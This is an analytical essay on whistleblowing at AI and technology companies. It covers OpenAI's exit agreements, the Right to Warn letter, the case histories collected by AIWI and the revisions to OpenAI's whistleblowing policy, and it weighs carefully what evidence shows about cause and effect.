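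The figure of five is more misleading, because it counts people who chose to speak publicly in roughly the first ten days after the memo. OpenAI's own statements imply that it released far more people. On 23 May it confirmed that it was releasing "a majority of past employees", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In August a spokesperson said that OpenAI had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees back in May", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). "All" is probably too strong, since NDTV reported that OpenAI still reserved an exception for specific cases in its 31 July letter to senators.

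Piper offered some independent evidence of the releases in a comment on the LessWrong post. She wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the memo all told her later that OpenAI had released them. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual clauses. Those who signed earlier did not reliably get the email, but could get a release by asking. Piper had invited anyone still bound to contact her anonymously, so she was well placed to hear of exceptions.

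The secrecy clause helps explain why so few people spoke publicly. One former employee noticed that OpenAI had released him from his promise not to criticise it, but not from his promise to keep the agreement secret, and asked the company's permission before mentioning either promise. Hilton suggested that most people did not want to be part of a controversy.

OpenAI therefore seems to have released nearly everyone with a one-sided clause, though perhaps not in a form that a court would enforce. Barnes pointed out that the release came in an informal email, while the original agreement required both parties to sign any change. Mowshowitz (2024) objected in *OpenAI Fallout* that a company that does not "intend" to enforce a contract can change its mind. People with mutual clauses may still have been bound. Piper named Sutskever as one of them and thought the OpenAI leaders who left to found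 Anthropic were probably others.

### The letter of 4 June

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, organised the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, approached Kokotajlo after Vox's first report and represented the group without charge.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former employees of OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

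The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
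2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let people raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

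The fourth principle is the most radical, but the signatories accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, people should try that first. Until then, they should remain free to go public. The second principle would give an outside organisation a formal role, which no company had offered at the time. AIWI's Third Opinion later came close to that role, but it cannot take confidential information without the companies' agreement.

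Some readers thought the letter contained too little about actual dangers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticised the signatories for not connecting their general fears to particular products and decisions, or explaining what safe development would look like. Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

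The signatories had answered this objection in the letter, saying that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns. Platformer accepted this as a possible explanation. It fits Kokotajlo's case well, because refusing to sign the exit agreement did not cancel the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining. But outsiders cannot test it, because someone with serious evidence and someone with only a general worry would give the same reply.

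The one specific complaint had substance. Microsoft later reversed its denial and admitted to testing an early version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it, according to Office of Senator Warren (2024), a letter to Altman from the senator and Representative Lori Trahan. On 12 July, The Washington Post reported employees' claims that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. These disclosures are better evidence of danger than anything in the Right to Warn letter. They also suggest that insiders could describe particular failures when a reporter protected their identities, or when they were willing to take the legal risk.

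### The SEC complaint and the letters from Congress

On 13 July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. AIWI dates the complaint to July, but it was probably filed earlier. Kohn (2024) explains in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his law firm filed a formal complaint for one or more current or former employees, then sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. Nobody has said publicly whether these clients had also signed the Right to Warn letter.

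The complaint relied on the SEC's rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. As Warren's office summarised the allegations, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The whistleblowers also alleged that employees had to give up any whistleblower award. They wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI was already reforming its contracts, to deter other companies from doing the same. AIWI found no public sign of whether the SEC acted.

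Members of Congress then wrote to Altman three times in less than three weeks. Five senators led by Brian Schatz sent the first letter on 22 July, asking him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked for a commitment to remove any other terms that could penalise employees who spoke publicly, such as exclusion from tender offers (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

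Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI had voided the clauses in May, then sent a further message and updated its documents in July. Kwon also described the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI had introduced in March.

On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa who had campaigned against restrictive agreements for a decade, wrote to ask OpenAI for copies of its revised contracts and the number of employees who had sought its permission to speak to federal authorities. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that whistleblowers had already given his office the letter to the SEC. Warren and Trahan followed on 8 August with harder questions about the hotline. They asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, what had resulted, and whether OpenAI had disciplined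 anyone who used it. The answers would have shown whether the hotline worked, which could not be judged from OpenAI's description of it.

In October OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, and said it "has long had" the policy. AIWI's case study gives the October date in its main text but wrongly gives April in its summary.

### What the companies have done on each principle

The companies have moved furthest on non-disparagement, the subject of the first principle. OpenAI dropped its standard clause but was less clear about tender offers. When Vox asked whether it would exclude people from them, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". Mowshowitz noted that this is not a promise to treat people equally regardless of what they have signed or said.

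Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. After people discussed them publicly in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms. Google did not respond to reporters' questions about the letter. According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each received 7.

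OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline when the letter was published. Its Integrity Line, which takes reports at any hour, opened in March 2024 according to Kwon, or in April according to AIWI. The signatories wanted more than a company hotline. They asked for anonymity that users could verify, and a route to regulators and an independent organisation as well as to the board. None of the three companies appears to have set up an independent route. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had still not published their whistleblowing policies in July 2025, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025). Anthropic later shared details of its policy and promised to publish it, and OpenAI expanded its own policy in January 2026.

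The third principle, a culture of open criticism, is the hardest to assess from outside. OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial". In August 2024 Altman encouraged current and former employees to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company's policy protected employees who went to any government agency, but did not mention employees who went to the public.

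Former employees have become more willing to criticise OpenAI openly. Fortune reported that in April 2025 twelve of them, again represented by Lessig, asked a court to let them support part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, and accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. The old exit agreement would have made that very risky for anyone who had signed it. Conditions for current staff are less clear. Nanda kept his job at Google DeepMind after signing the letter and now leads a research team there, which is encouraging but only one case. Saunders and Ziegler have moved to Anthropic. OpenAI's security team, by contrast, later built a tool to search for the sources of leaks.

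No company seems to have accepted the fourth principle. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against employees who report through its channels and recognises their right to go to government agencies. Anthropic's statement about its agreements may go further, but AIWI does not describe it as permission to disclose confidential information publicly. The companies have a reasonable objection, because details of a dangerous model could help a rival or a criminal as well as warn the public. According to The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar argument when they lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, saying that the laws could expose trade secrets.

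### What made OpenAI change

The dates help to separate the possible causes.

| 2024 | OpenAI's step | Events shortly before or at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| March or April | Opens the Integrity Line | No public dispute over the exit agreement yet |
| 17–18 May | Promises not to cancel vested equity | Piper reveals the agreement |
| 22–23 May | Drops the standard clause and releases most former staff | Vox publishes the documents |
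| July | Writes to staff again and updates its documents | The SEC complaint becomes public, and five senators write to Altman |
| October | Publishes its policy | Two more letters from Congress in August |

The press has the strongest claim to having caused the changes in May. Kokotajlo had refused to sign in April and said so publicly on 11 May, but OpenAI announced nothing until Piper's article appeared, and then responded within a day. Its concessions also matched the content of the reporting: it dropped the threat to equity after the first article, and the clause itself after the documents showed how it had obtained signatures. Even AIWI's founder credits the press: Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI "backed down in the face of media coverage".

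Much of the pressure probably came from current employees. People inside OpenAI told Vox that its first article had caused an uproar there. Staff had just learned that the company might be able to take back most of their pay, so they had a personal reason to object whatever they thought about AI safety. A warning about a dangerous model would not threaten employees' savings in the same way, so a company might respond to it much more slowly.

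OpenAI says it was already fixing the problem. Kwon told employees that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier. But Mowshowitz points out that Piper had published exit papers dated 29 April with similar language, and OpenAI was still enforcing seven-day deadlines that spring. Without any publicity, OpenAI might have changed the wording for future leavers, but it seems much less likely that it would have written to hundreds of former employees to release them from a clause they were forbidden to mention.

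Kokotajlo's refusal gave reporters a named person and a large sum of money to write about. Vox described another former employee who had resisted, and a few others had left without accepting the terms, so Mowshowitz exaggerates when he says that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo refused. Kokotajlo was unusual in saying publicly that he had refused. It is unclear whether his comment prompted Piper's investigation. One LessWrong user thought it plausible, but AIWI notes that Piper has not confirmed it. By 17 May she had seen the agreement, and former employees gave her many of the later documents, so she did not depend on Kokotajlo's account alone.

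The letter cannot have caused any of the concessions in May. Anthropic also says it began removing its own clauses three days before the letter appeared. The letter may have contributed to what came later by keeping the subject in the news and bringing it to Congress's attention. Grassley cited it directly. The five senators cited The New York Times's article about it, along with four other news reports. Warren and Trahan quoted the letter as saying that employees had "lost confidence" in OpenAI, but the letter does not contain those words, and their footnote cites the same Times article. Some of the letter's influence in Washington therefore came through the press.

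The cause of the October publication is harder to establish. By then OpenAI had faced the letter, the SEC complaint and questions from eight members of Congress, and any of these could have led it to publish a policy it already had. Whistleblower-Netzwerk says only that publication followed the revelations about the exit agreements. AIWI also credits the case with influencing legislation, though it concedes in its 2026 announcement that the direct link is unknown.

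In AIWI's account of the events of May, none of the standing support organisations played a part. Lessig offered his help only after Vox's first report, which had already forced OpenAI to start backing down. His advice may have mattered more to the letter, since four of its signatories still worked at OpenAI. Support might have made the most difference to the people who left before Kokotajlo, some of whom had a week to decide and met resistance when they asked for time to find a lawyer. When one former employee did get legal advice, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his equity but then threatened to stop him from selling it.

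## Case histories from Facebook, Google, Tesla and Microsoft

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements is one of 22 case histories that AIWI published in March 2026. AIWI started with more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and has so far written up these 22, which concern AI safety or the leading AI developers. Six have a named whistleblower: Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Frances Haugen of Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, and Shane Jones of Microsoft. In the other 16, insiders spoke to the press anonymously. AIWI found that all six named cases affected the company involved.

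### Why six out of six is not a success rate

AIWI counts closer scrutiny from the public or regulators as an effect on the company, alongside changes to products and policies. A whistleblower can hardly become well known without drawing public scrutiny to the company, so almost any case AIWI could have found would count as having an effect.

A stricter definition would not solve the problem, because successful disclosures are more likely to become known. Suppose that 1,000 insiders raise concerns and 50 of them bring about change. Reporters cover 40 of those 50, but only 10 of the 950 who got nowhere. Anyone who studied the 50 published cases would find a success rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate was 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the SEC's figures show how many reports never become stories. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker,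 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. The ratio of awards to tips is not a success rate, because awards come only after long investigations and a tip can be useful without earning one.

Beri and Baker had the same difficulty in their own study, and they acknowledge that their sample includes only successful disclosures and favours famous ones. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. Random selection stopped them from favouring cases that suited their argument, but it still excluded anyone missing from the lists.

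AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review their own case histories but did not contact the companies. Its collection is therefore more reliable on what the whistleblowers did than on why the companies changed. In its announcement, AIWI also claims more than its evidence supports about Kokotajlo's influence on legislation, although it concedes that the direct link is unknown. It also says the named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, but its collection lists only external channels for Haugen and Kokotajlo.

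A single case can still show how a disclosure led to a change, if enough dated documents survive. Haugen's case has the most.

### Frances Haugen and Whistleblower Aid

Haugen was a lead product manager on Facebook's Civic Misinformation team, which worked on election interference. Facebook disbanded the team after the November 2020 US election. Haugen thought the root of the company's problems was a 2018 change to the algorithm that chooses what users see. The changed algorithm favoured posts that provoked a reaction, and she alleged that this spread angry and extreme material.

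Haugen had raised part of this internally. In UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), a transcript of her testimony in London, she says she repeatedly warned that critical teams were understaffed. She was told that Facebook did "unimaginable things with far fewer resources" than anyone would think possible. She also saw things that worried her about national security but had no idea whom to tell, whereas a bus driver, she said, would have a safety number to call on the break-room wall.

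Accounts differ on whom Haugen contacted first. AIWI's *Frances Haugen* says it was a lawyer at Whistleblower Aid. The European Parliament's press release *Frances Haugen to MEPs* says she contacted The Wall Street Journal shortly after Facebook disbanded her team. If she went to the newspaper first, it would probably have published something even without a support organisation, and Whistleblower Aid's influence would lie in what she did besides talking to a reporter.

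Its founder, John Tye, described that work in The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021). A mutual colleague suggested that Haugen call him, and they spoke for about 20 minutes on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Tye first advised her to file with the SEC. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to be adversarial towards the company. Tye argued that filing would legally protect her from retaliation, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act. Haugen agreed, and filed eight complaints alleging that Facebook had misled investors. Her initial reluctance makes this unusually clear evidence that an adviser changed what a whistleblower did.

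Haugen's legal protection was not certain, because she had left Facebook in May 2021 and Dodd-Frank's whistleblower protections mainly concern punishment at work. Tye expected courts to protect former employees, as they had under another whistleblower statute, but he could cite no ruling on Dodd-Frank. He also said that Haugen's confidentiality agreement with Facebook expressly allowed her to communicate with the SEC and Congress. That permission would not obviously cover giving documents to a newspaper.

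Whistleblower Aid charges clients no fees but takes a small share of any SEC award, so it has some financial interest in recommending reporting to the SEC. Tye's legal reason is still valid, because *Digital Realty* had made a report to the SEC a condition of Dodd-Frank's protection.

Whistleblower Aid also assembled a team to redact Haugen's documents before they went to Congress, and paid for security, media coaching, travel and equipment. By 9 October 2021 it had spent well over $250,000, equal to more than a sixth of its 2024 revenue. Tye said the organisation could not appeal for money while a case was secret, and that most of the work was over by the time the public heard of it. The online appeal for Haugen at first sought $10,000, and Whistleblower Aid later increased the target to $50,000.

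Haugen at first wanted to remain anonymous. Tye thought this reasonable, but told her she could not stay fully anonymous if she wanted a public voice on policy. She gave her name on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate committee two days later. Later that month, almost 20 news outlets began publishing coordinated stories based on the documents.

Facebook disputed her account. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that several of the claims "don't make any sense", and spokespeople pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had not attended high-level meetings. After the Journal's reports, the company paused work on a version of Instagram for younger users and reportedly delayed other products. It also published reports on its safety work, but AIWI could not tell how far these addressed Haugen's central allegations. Haugen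 said in 2022 that the company, by then called Meta, had made few meaningful changes.

Regulators' response was also mixed. The Federal Trade Commission later tried to reopen a 2020 case against Meta to stop it making money from children's data. AIWI mentions no SEC penalty from Haugen's complaints, although Tye had expected the SEC to be among the agencies most likely to act.

Facebook described the documents as "stolen" but never sued Haugen. The Markup's editor, Julia Angwin, suggested that her careful legal route might be the reason. AIWI reports another view, that suing would have further damaged the company's reputation. Haugen went on to start a non-profit, publish a memoir and do research for two universities. Few whistleblowers do as well. Among Beri and Baker's 30 prominent cases, disclosure harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

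### Did Haugen's testimony shape European and British law?

In its announcement, AIWI says that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which both require online platforms to reduce certain harms to users. In its case history, it says more cautiously that her disclosures "fed into" them. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government published its draft Bill in May 2021, about four months before the Journal's first articles, so any influence must be in the changes lawmakers made afterwards.

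Haugen spoke to the European Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee in November 2021, before it voted on its amendments to the proposed Digital Services Act. She praised the proposal for regulating how platforms work instead of what people may say. She also asked lawmakers to make companies disclose how they rank content, hold individuals responsible for decisions, and avoid exemptions for trade secrets and media organisations. Members asked her whether the proposal's requirements for platforms to assess and reduce risks were strong enough.

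The best evidence that Haugen changed the law's text comes from Christel Schaldemose, the European Parliament's lead negotiator. In *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations* (2025), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, Schaldemose traced the law's concern with systemic risks to public health to the debate about Haugen. She gave the example of a young person who searches for healthy food and ends up seeing only material about anorexia. Haugen had given almost the same example to the British Parliament.

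A comparison of the drafts partly supports Schaldemose's memory. The Commission's 2020 proposal mentioned public health only as something that deliberate manipulation of a platform might damage. The final Act requires very large platforms to assess any negative effects on public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. It therefore covers harm to teenagers from a recommendation system that nobody has manipulated, which the proposal covered less clearly.

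Haugen probably helped to broaden this part of the Act. Schaldemose, a negotiator, connected Haugen with a particular provision, which is much better evidence than a general claim of influence. But Schaldemose was speaking more than three years after the hearing, to an American audience for whom Haugen was a natural example. The committee was also already discussing amendments when Haugen arrived, and somebody else might have won the same change.

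Haugen seems mainly to have strengthened other members' existing views. The committee's chair, Anna Cavazzini, said in a statement published by the European Parliament that the hearing had shown "once again" how urgently Europe needed rules. Halgand-Mishra and Shultz report in *The Facebook Files, One year later* that Haugen also urged lawmakers in March 2022 to give civil-society researchers access to platforms' data. Civil-society groups had their own reasons to want this access, so it is hard to credit her with the result.

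The case that Haugen influenced the British law is weaker. She testified on 25 October 2021 to a joint parliamentary committee examining the draft Bill. A member asked whether it was a mistake for the Bill to cover harm to individuals but not to society. Haugen called the omission "a grave danger to democracy". She also suggested that large Facebook groups should have to check every post, and that Facebook should publish results from its experiments on users.

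The committee's chair, Damian Collins, cited Haugen's evidence when MPs debated the committee's report in January 2022, using it to argue that platforms' own systems direct people towards hate and abuse, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Bill Report Debate* (2022). In the same speech he cited Facebook's finding that over 60 per cent of people who joined groups with extremist content did so because Facebook recommended them. He had put that figure to Haugen at the hearing, saying the Journal had reported it the year before, so he had evidence for his argument before he met her.

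In March 2022 the UK government announced that it had adopted 66 of the committee's recommendations. Its *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022) lists new duties on fraudulent advertising, pornography sites and anonymous abuse among the main changes. None of these was Haugen's main concern, and the government's summary mentions neither her nor harm to society. The government rejected the committee's proposals to rebuild the Bill around a set of safety objectives and to make the regulator's codes binding.

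One change is more closely related to Haugen's evidence. The government agreed that criminal sanctions for failing to comply with the regulator's demands for information would take effect soon after the Bill became law. Haugen had told the committee that Facebook's published statistics were misleading, which is a good argument for such sanctions. But the draft Bill already included them, and the government only brought them forward. "Directly shaped" overstates her influence on the changes announced in March. She may have influenced later amendments, since Parliament scheduled her to testify on the revised Bill in May 2022.

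The US Congress has not passed the two main bills Haugen supported, on children's safety and on researchers' access to data. Whistleblower Aid can still claim some credit for whatever she achieved in Europe. Tye said Haugen could not have afforded the legal help, travel and security, and without them she might have testified later or not at all.

### Google, Tesla and Microsoft

AIWI's other named cases involve less documented help. Poulson worked for two years as a research scientist in Google's AI division. In 2018 he spent about a month asking managers to explain Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China. He resigned in protest and spoke publicly, and Google later ended the project. AIWI says he contributed to that decision, and lists collective action by Google employees as the support he received. His colleagues may have influenced the decision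 more than he did, because Google still needed them after he left. Poulson later ran Tech Inquiry, a non-profit that scrutinises technology companies, according to Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments*.

Gebru led work on AI ethics at Google and wrote about the risks of large language models, including their environmental effects. According to AIWI, her manager approved a paper in 2020, but executives blocked its publication and Google then pushed her out. Colleagues and the public supported her with petitions and an open letter that gathered 7,000 signatures, and members of Congress questioned the company. Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led the ethics team, after she protested against Gebru's dismissal. Mitchell later said she had been "terrified" of never getting another job in technology, according to San Francisco Public Press.

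AIWI says Gebru's case contributed to the creation of a new responsible AI unit at Google. Platformer describes a less flattering pattern, in which companies respond to dissent by dissolving the team that raised it and declaring its work everyone's responsibility, and gives Gebru's team as a variant. The reorganisation at Google could therefore be a reform or a way to avoid one, depending partly on whether the new unit could delay a product or publish findings that executives disliked.

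Krupski's case could have the largest effect on safety. He reported dangers at Tesla in Norway after helping prevent an accident there, and AIWI says the company responded with surveillance and sanctions. He then took his concerns, including those about Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, to American regulators and the public. AIWI says his reports contributed to the recall of 2 million vehicles. He won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but remains unemployed.

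Naomi Colvin of Blueprint for Free Speech, which supports whistleblowers, wrote this case history for AIWI. The word "contributed" could mean that Krupski's evidence was decisive or that it confirmed what regulators already knew. A regulator considering a recall that large would normally also have crash reports and test results. The regulator's own account of why it acted would be the best evidence of what Krupski added.

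Jones's case was easier for outsiders to check. In 2024 Jones warned that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's AI image generator, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Jones raised the problem internally, then went to the FTC and the Senate, with public support through the press and LinkedIn. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features, and Jones still works there. Anyone with access to the tool could test the claim by entering a prompt, so Jones did not need to reveal secret documents. This may help explain why Microsoft made changes and Jones kept the job.

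### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the limits of comparing cases

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a book critical of the company. Her case is not among AIWI's six. Meta's staff attacked the book on social media, and the company enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting it. Transformer reported that the restriction was still in force in late 2025. During an appearance in London with the writer Cory Doctorow, Wynn-Williams made a show of sealing her lips and gestured to him to answer whenever the conversation approached Facebook.

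Haugen and Wynn-Williams both criticised Meta, but the company took legal action only against Wynn-Williams. Whistleblower Aid's support for Haugen may have contributed to this, but the cases also differed in at least two other ways. Haugen took her evidence to the SEC and Congress, where the law and her contract gave her some protection, while Wynn-Williams published a book. Meta also seems to have become more aggressive towards former staff after Joel Kaplan replaced Nick Clegg as head of global affairs, according to Transformer. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most.

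Of the six named cases, AIWI could confirm legal support for Haugen, Kokotajlo and Krupski, but not for Gebru, Jones or Poulson. The cases without confirmed legal help did not obviously achieve less, since they include one cancelled product and one modified product. Legal help did not clearly protect people's careers either. Krupski won in court but cannot find work, while Jones, who has no known lawyer, kept the job.

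This does not mean lawyers are useless, because people are more likely to hire one when they expect trouble. Haugen, for example, had tens of thousands of pages of confidential documents and a powerful opponent. A fair comparison would need someone who took similar risks at a similar company without help, but that person might have stayed silent or never become known.

Even a perfect match between legal help and good outcomes among six people would be weak evidence that the help worked. If three of the six did well afterwards and legal help made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that those three were exactly the three with confirmed help. The actual match is much less close. These cases can establish that certain things are possible, such as a lawyer persuading a reluctant client to file with the SEC, but not how often help works.

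### The anonymous cases

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes the 16 anonymous cases, which AIWI selected from 30 because it thought they related to AI safety. The table gives five of them.

| What insiders disclosed | Sources | What AIWI says followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children | One Meta employee | Meta revised the rules, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate began an investigation |
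| OpenAI had cut safety tests from months to days | Eight people familiar with the tests | METR supported the account, and Congress took an interest |
| xAI's Grok had sometimes produced child sexual abuse material, and the company reported none to the authorities in 2024 | More than 30 current and former workers | Criminal investigations in France and Malaysia |
| OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms | Four people familiar with the matter | Wide press coverage |
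| The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on military use | Six people, including government officials | An industry-wide debate about military use |

The Meta case offers the best evidence of an effect, because the company confirmed that the document the insider disclosed was real and then revised it. AIWI's claim about a French police raid on xAI is less convincing. AIWI lists the raid among the consequences of anonymous disclosures and notes that it came days after a Washington Post article in February 2026. But by AIWI's account, the criminal investigations were already under way, and police would be unlikely to plan a raid in a few days because of a newspaper story. The workers' disclosures of September 2025 are a more plausible influence.

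AIWI also says that anonymous disclosures in one year outnumbered the named cases it had documented across nearly a decade. That comparison is unsound because AIWI selected both groups and used different units to count them. A named case is one person or campaign, while an anonymous case is a news story that may have dozens of sources. Some of those sources were not company insiders. The Anthropic story relied partly on Pentagon officials, and a story about legal demands that OpenAI sent to its critics relied partly on non-profit leaders who gave their names. The totals are also wrong, since AIWI attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI but lists seven and six.

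Haugen's case allows a better comparison because she was anonymous at first. The documents were enough to start a political inquiry, as the Journal's articles led the Senate to question Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, on 30 September 2021, three days before Haugen gave her name. By testifying, Haugen could also explain the documents. Facebook had said that its systems found 97 per cent of the hate speech it removed, but Haugen told the British committee that, according to figures she had seen, it caught only 3 to 5 per cent of all hate speech. An anonymous source could have explained this to a reporter, but lawmakers could not have questioned that source in public.

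Anonymity should reduce the personal harm from whistleblowing, but AIWI does not report what later happened to most of the anonymous insiders. OpenAI's use of ChatGPT to look for leakers shows that they still face a risk. In Beri and Baker's sample, four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity and two of them later lost it. Both had leaked American government secrets, so their experience is weak evidence of the risk to someone at an AI company. AIWI also names no support organisation that helped the anonymous insiders. Some may have had a lawyer who advised them on what to say and how to avoid discovery, but if that advice worked, the public would probably never hear of it.

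## The campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies

A company's whistleblowing policy sets out which insiders may report, which problems they can report, who will look into them and what protection the company promises. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, Publish Your Policies, to get AI companies to publish theirs. Of the six companies it tracked, only OpenAI had already done so. Within six months OpenAI had replaced its policy with a longer one, and Anthropic had published a policy for one kind of report.

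Anyone can compare successive versions of a policy, but finding out why a company changed it is much harder.

### What AIWI asked for

AIWI launched the campaign on 30 July 2025 at National Whistleblower Day, an event on Capitol Hill where Koch spoke on a panel about AI, according to posts by AIWI (2025). More than 35 signatories joined, including former employees of AI companies, lawyers and academics. The campaign's main page, *AI Companies*, sets out three levels of transparency.

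| Level | What the company publishes | What outsiders can judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A statement that a policy exists, a general promise not to retaliate, a contact address or hotline | Almost nothing |
| 1 | The policy itself: whom and what it covers, channels, investigation steps and deadlines, appeals, protections, rights to report outside | What the company has promised |
| 2 | Results: numbers and outcomes of reports, retaliation complaints, reporters' satisfaction, staff trust, reviews of the system | Whether the company keeps its promises |

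AIWI asked every company to reach at least Level 1. It argued that publishing a whistleblowing policy reveals no trade secrets to rivals, because the policy contains procedures. Companies in other industries, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, already publish theirs. AIWI also cited a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54 per cent published statistics about their whistleblowing cases.

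A company's lawyers might see a different risk. AIWI wants a Level 1 policy to state clearly that it gives people rights they can enforce individually, and an employee could then use the policy against the company in court. AIWI insists that its levels measure openness, not quality, but this requirement depends on what the policy promises. On a strict reading, OpenAI would fail Level 1 because its policy contains no such statement. However, AIWI treats the items on its list as examples and gives OpenAI a "Yes", so in practice a company reaches Level 1 by publishing its main policy.

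### Private talks and a legal threat

AIWI approached the companies both privately and publicly. Some were supportive, according to The Information, but one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer reported that AIWI had contacted this company and run a campaign asking its employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. Koch said AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch, and that he was comfortable with AIWI's legal position. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

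Koch's is therefore the only public account of the letter, and outsiders cannot check what the company objected to. The letter shows that the campaign had reached someone senior enough to involve lawyers. Koch's discretion may have kept a negotiation going, but it also spared the company the embarrassment that a public campaign relies on.

The talks with OpenAI are better documented. AIWI reviewed the company's 2024 policy against the EU's whistleblowing directive and Transparency International's principles for internal systems. The reviewers included Jennifer Gibson of Psst, the San Francisco employment lawyer Sonya Smallets, and Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the work on ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. AIWI sent OpenAI's leadership 13 recommendations, five of which it called critical, and discussed them with the company. OpenAI issued its new policy on 12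 January 2026.

### OpenAI's policies of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* grew from three pages in 2024 to 13 in 2026, although the last four contain rules for particular countries.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith concern that a product could cause harm |
| Who handles reports | Unnamed "dedicated functions", with questions going to the legal team | The compliance team runs the hotline and tracks each concern |
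| Replies to the reporter | Case by case | For misconduct, a reply within 2 business days and an update within 30 days |
| Outside authorities | Agencies that enforce laws | Also Congress, with no need to notify OpenAI first |
| Anonymous reporters | Staff may not try to identify them | No such ban in the main text |

The wider definition of a safety concern is the most important change. In 2024 OpenAI left concerns about lawful product decisions to the teams that had made them. Employees can now report weak safeguards, gaps in testing or newly discovered dangers to the compliance team or through the anonymous hotline, even if nobody has broken a rule. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter wanted companies to hear this kind of warning.

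OpenAI promises much less in response to reports of safety concerns than to reports of misconduct. For misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

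The deadlines also appear only in the part of the policy that deals with misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge those reports within two business days and, unless there are special circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. Someone who raises a safety concern is told once the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for that.

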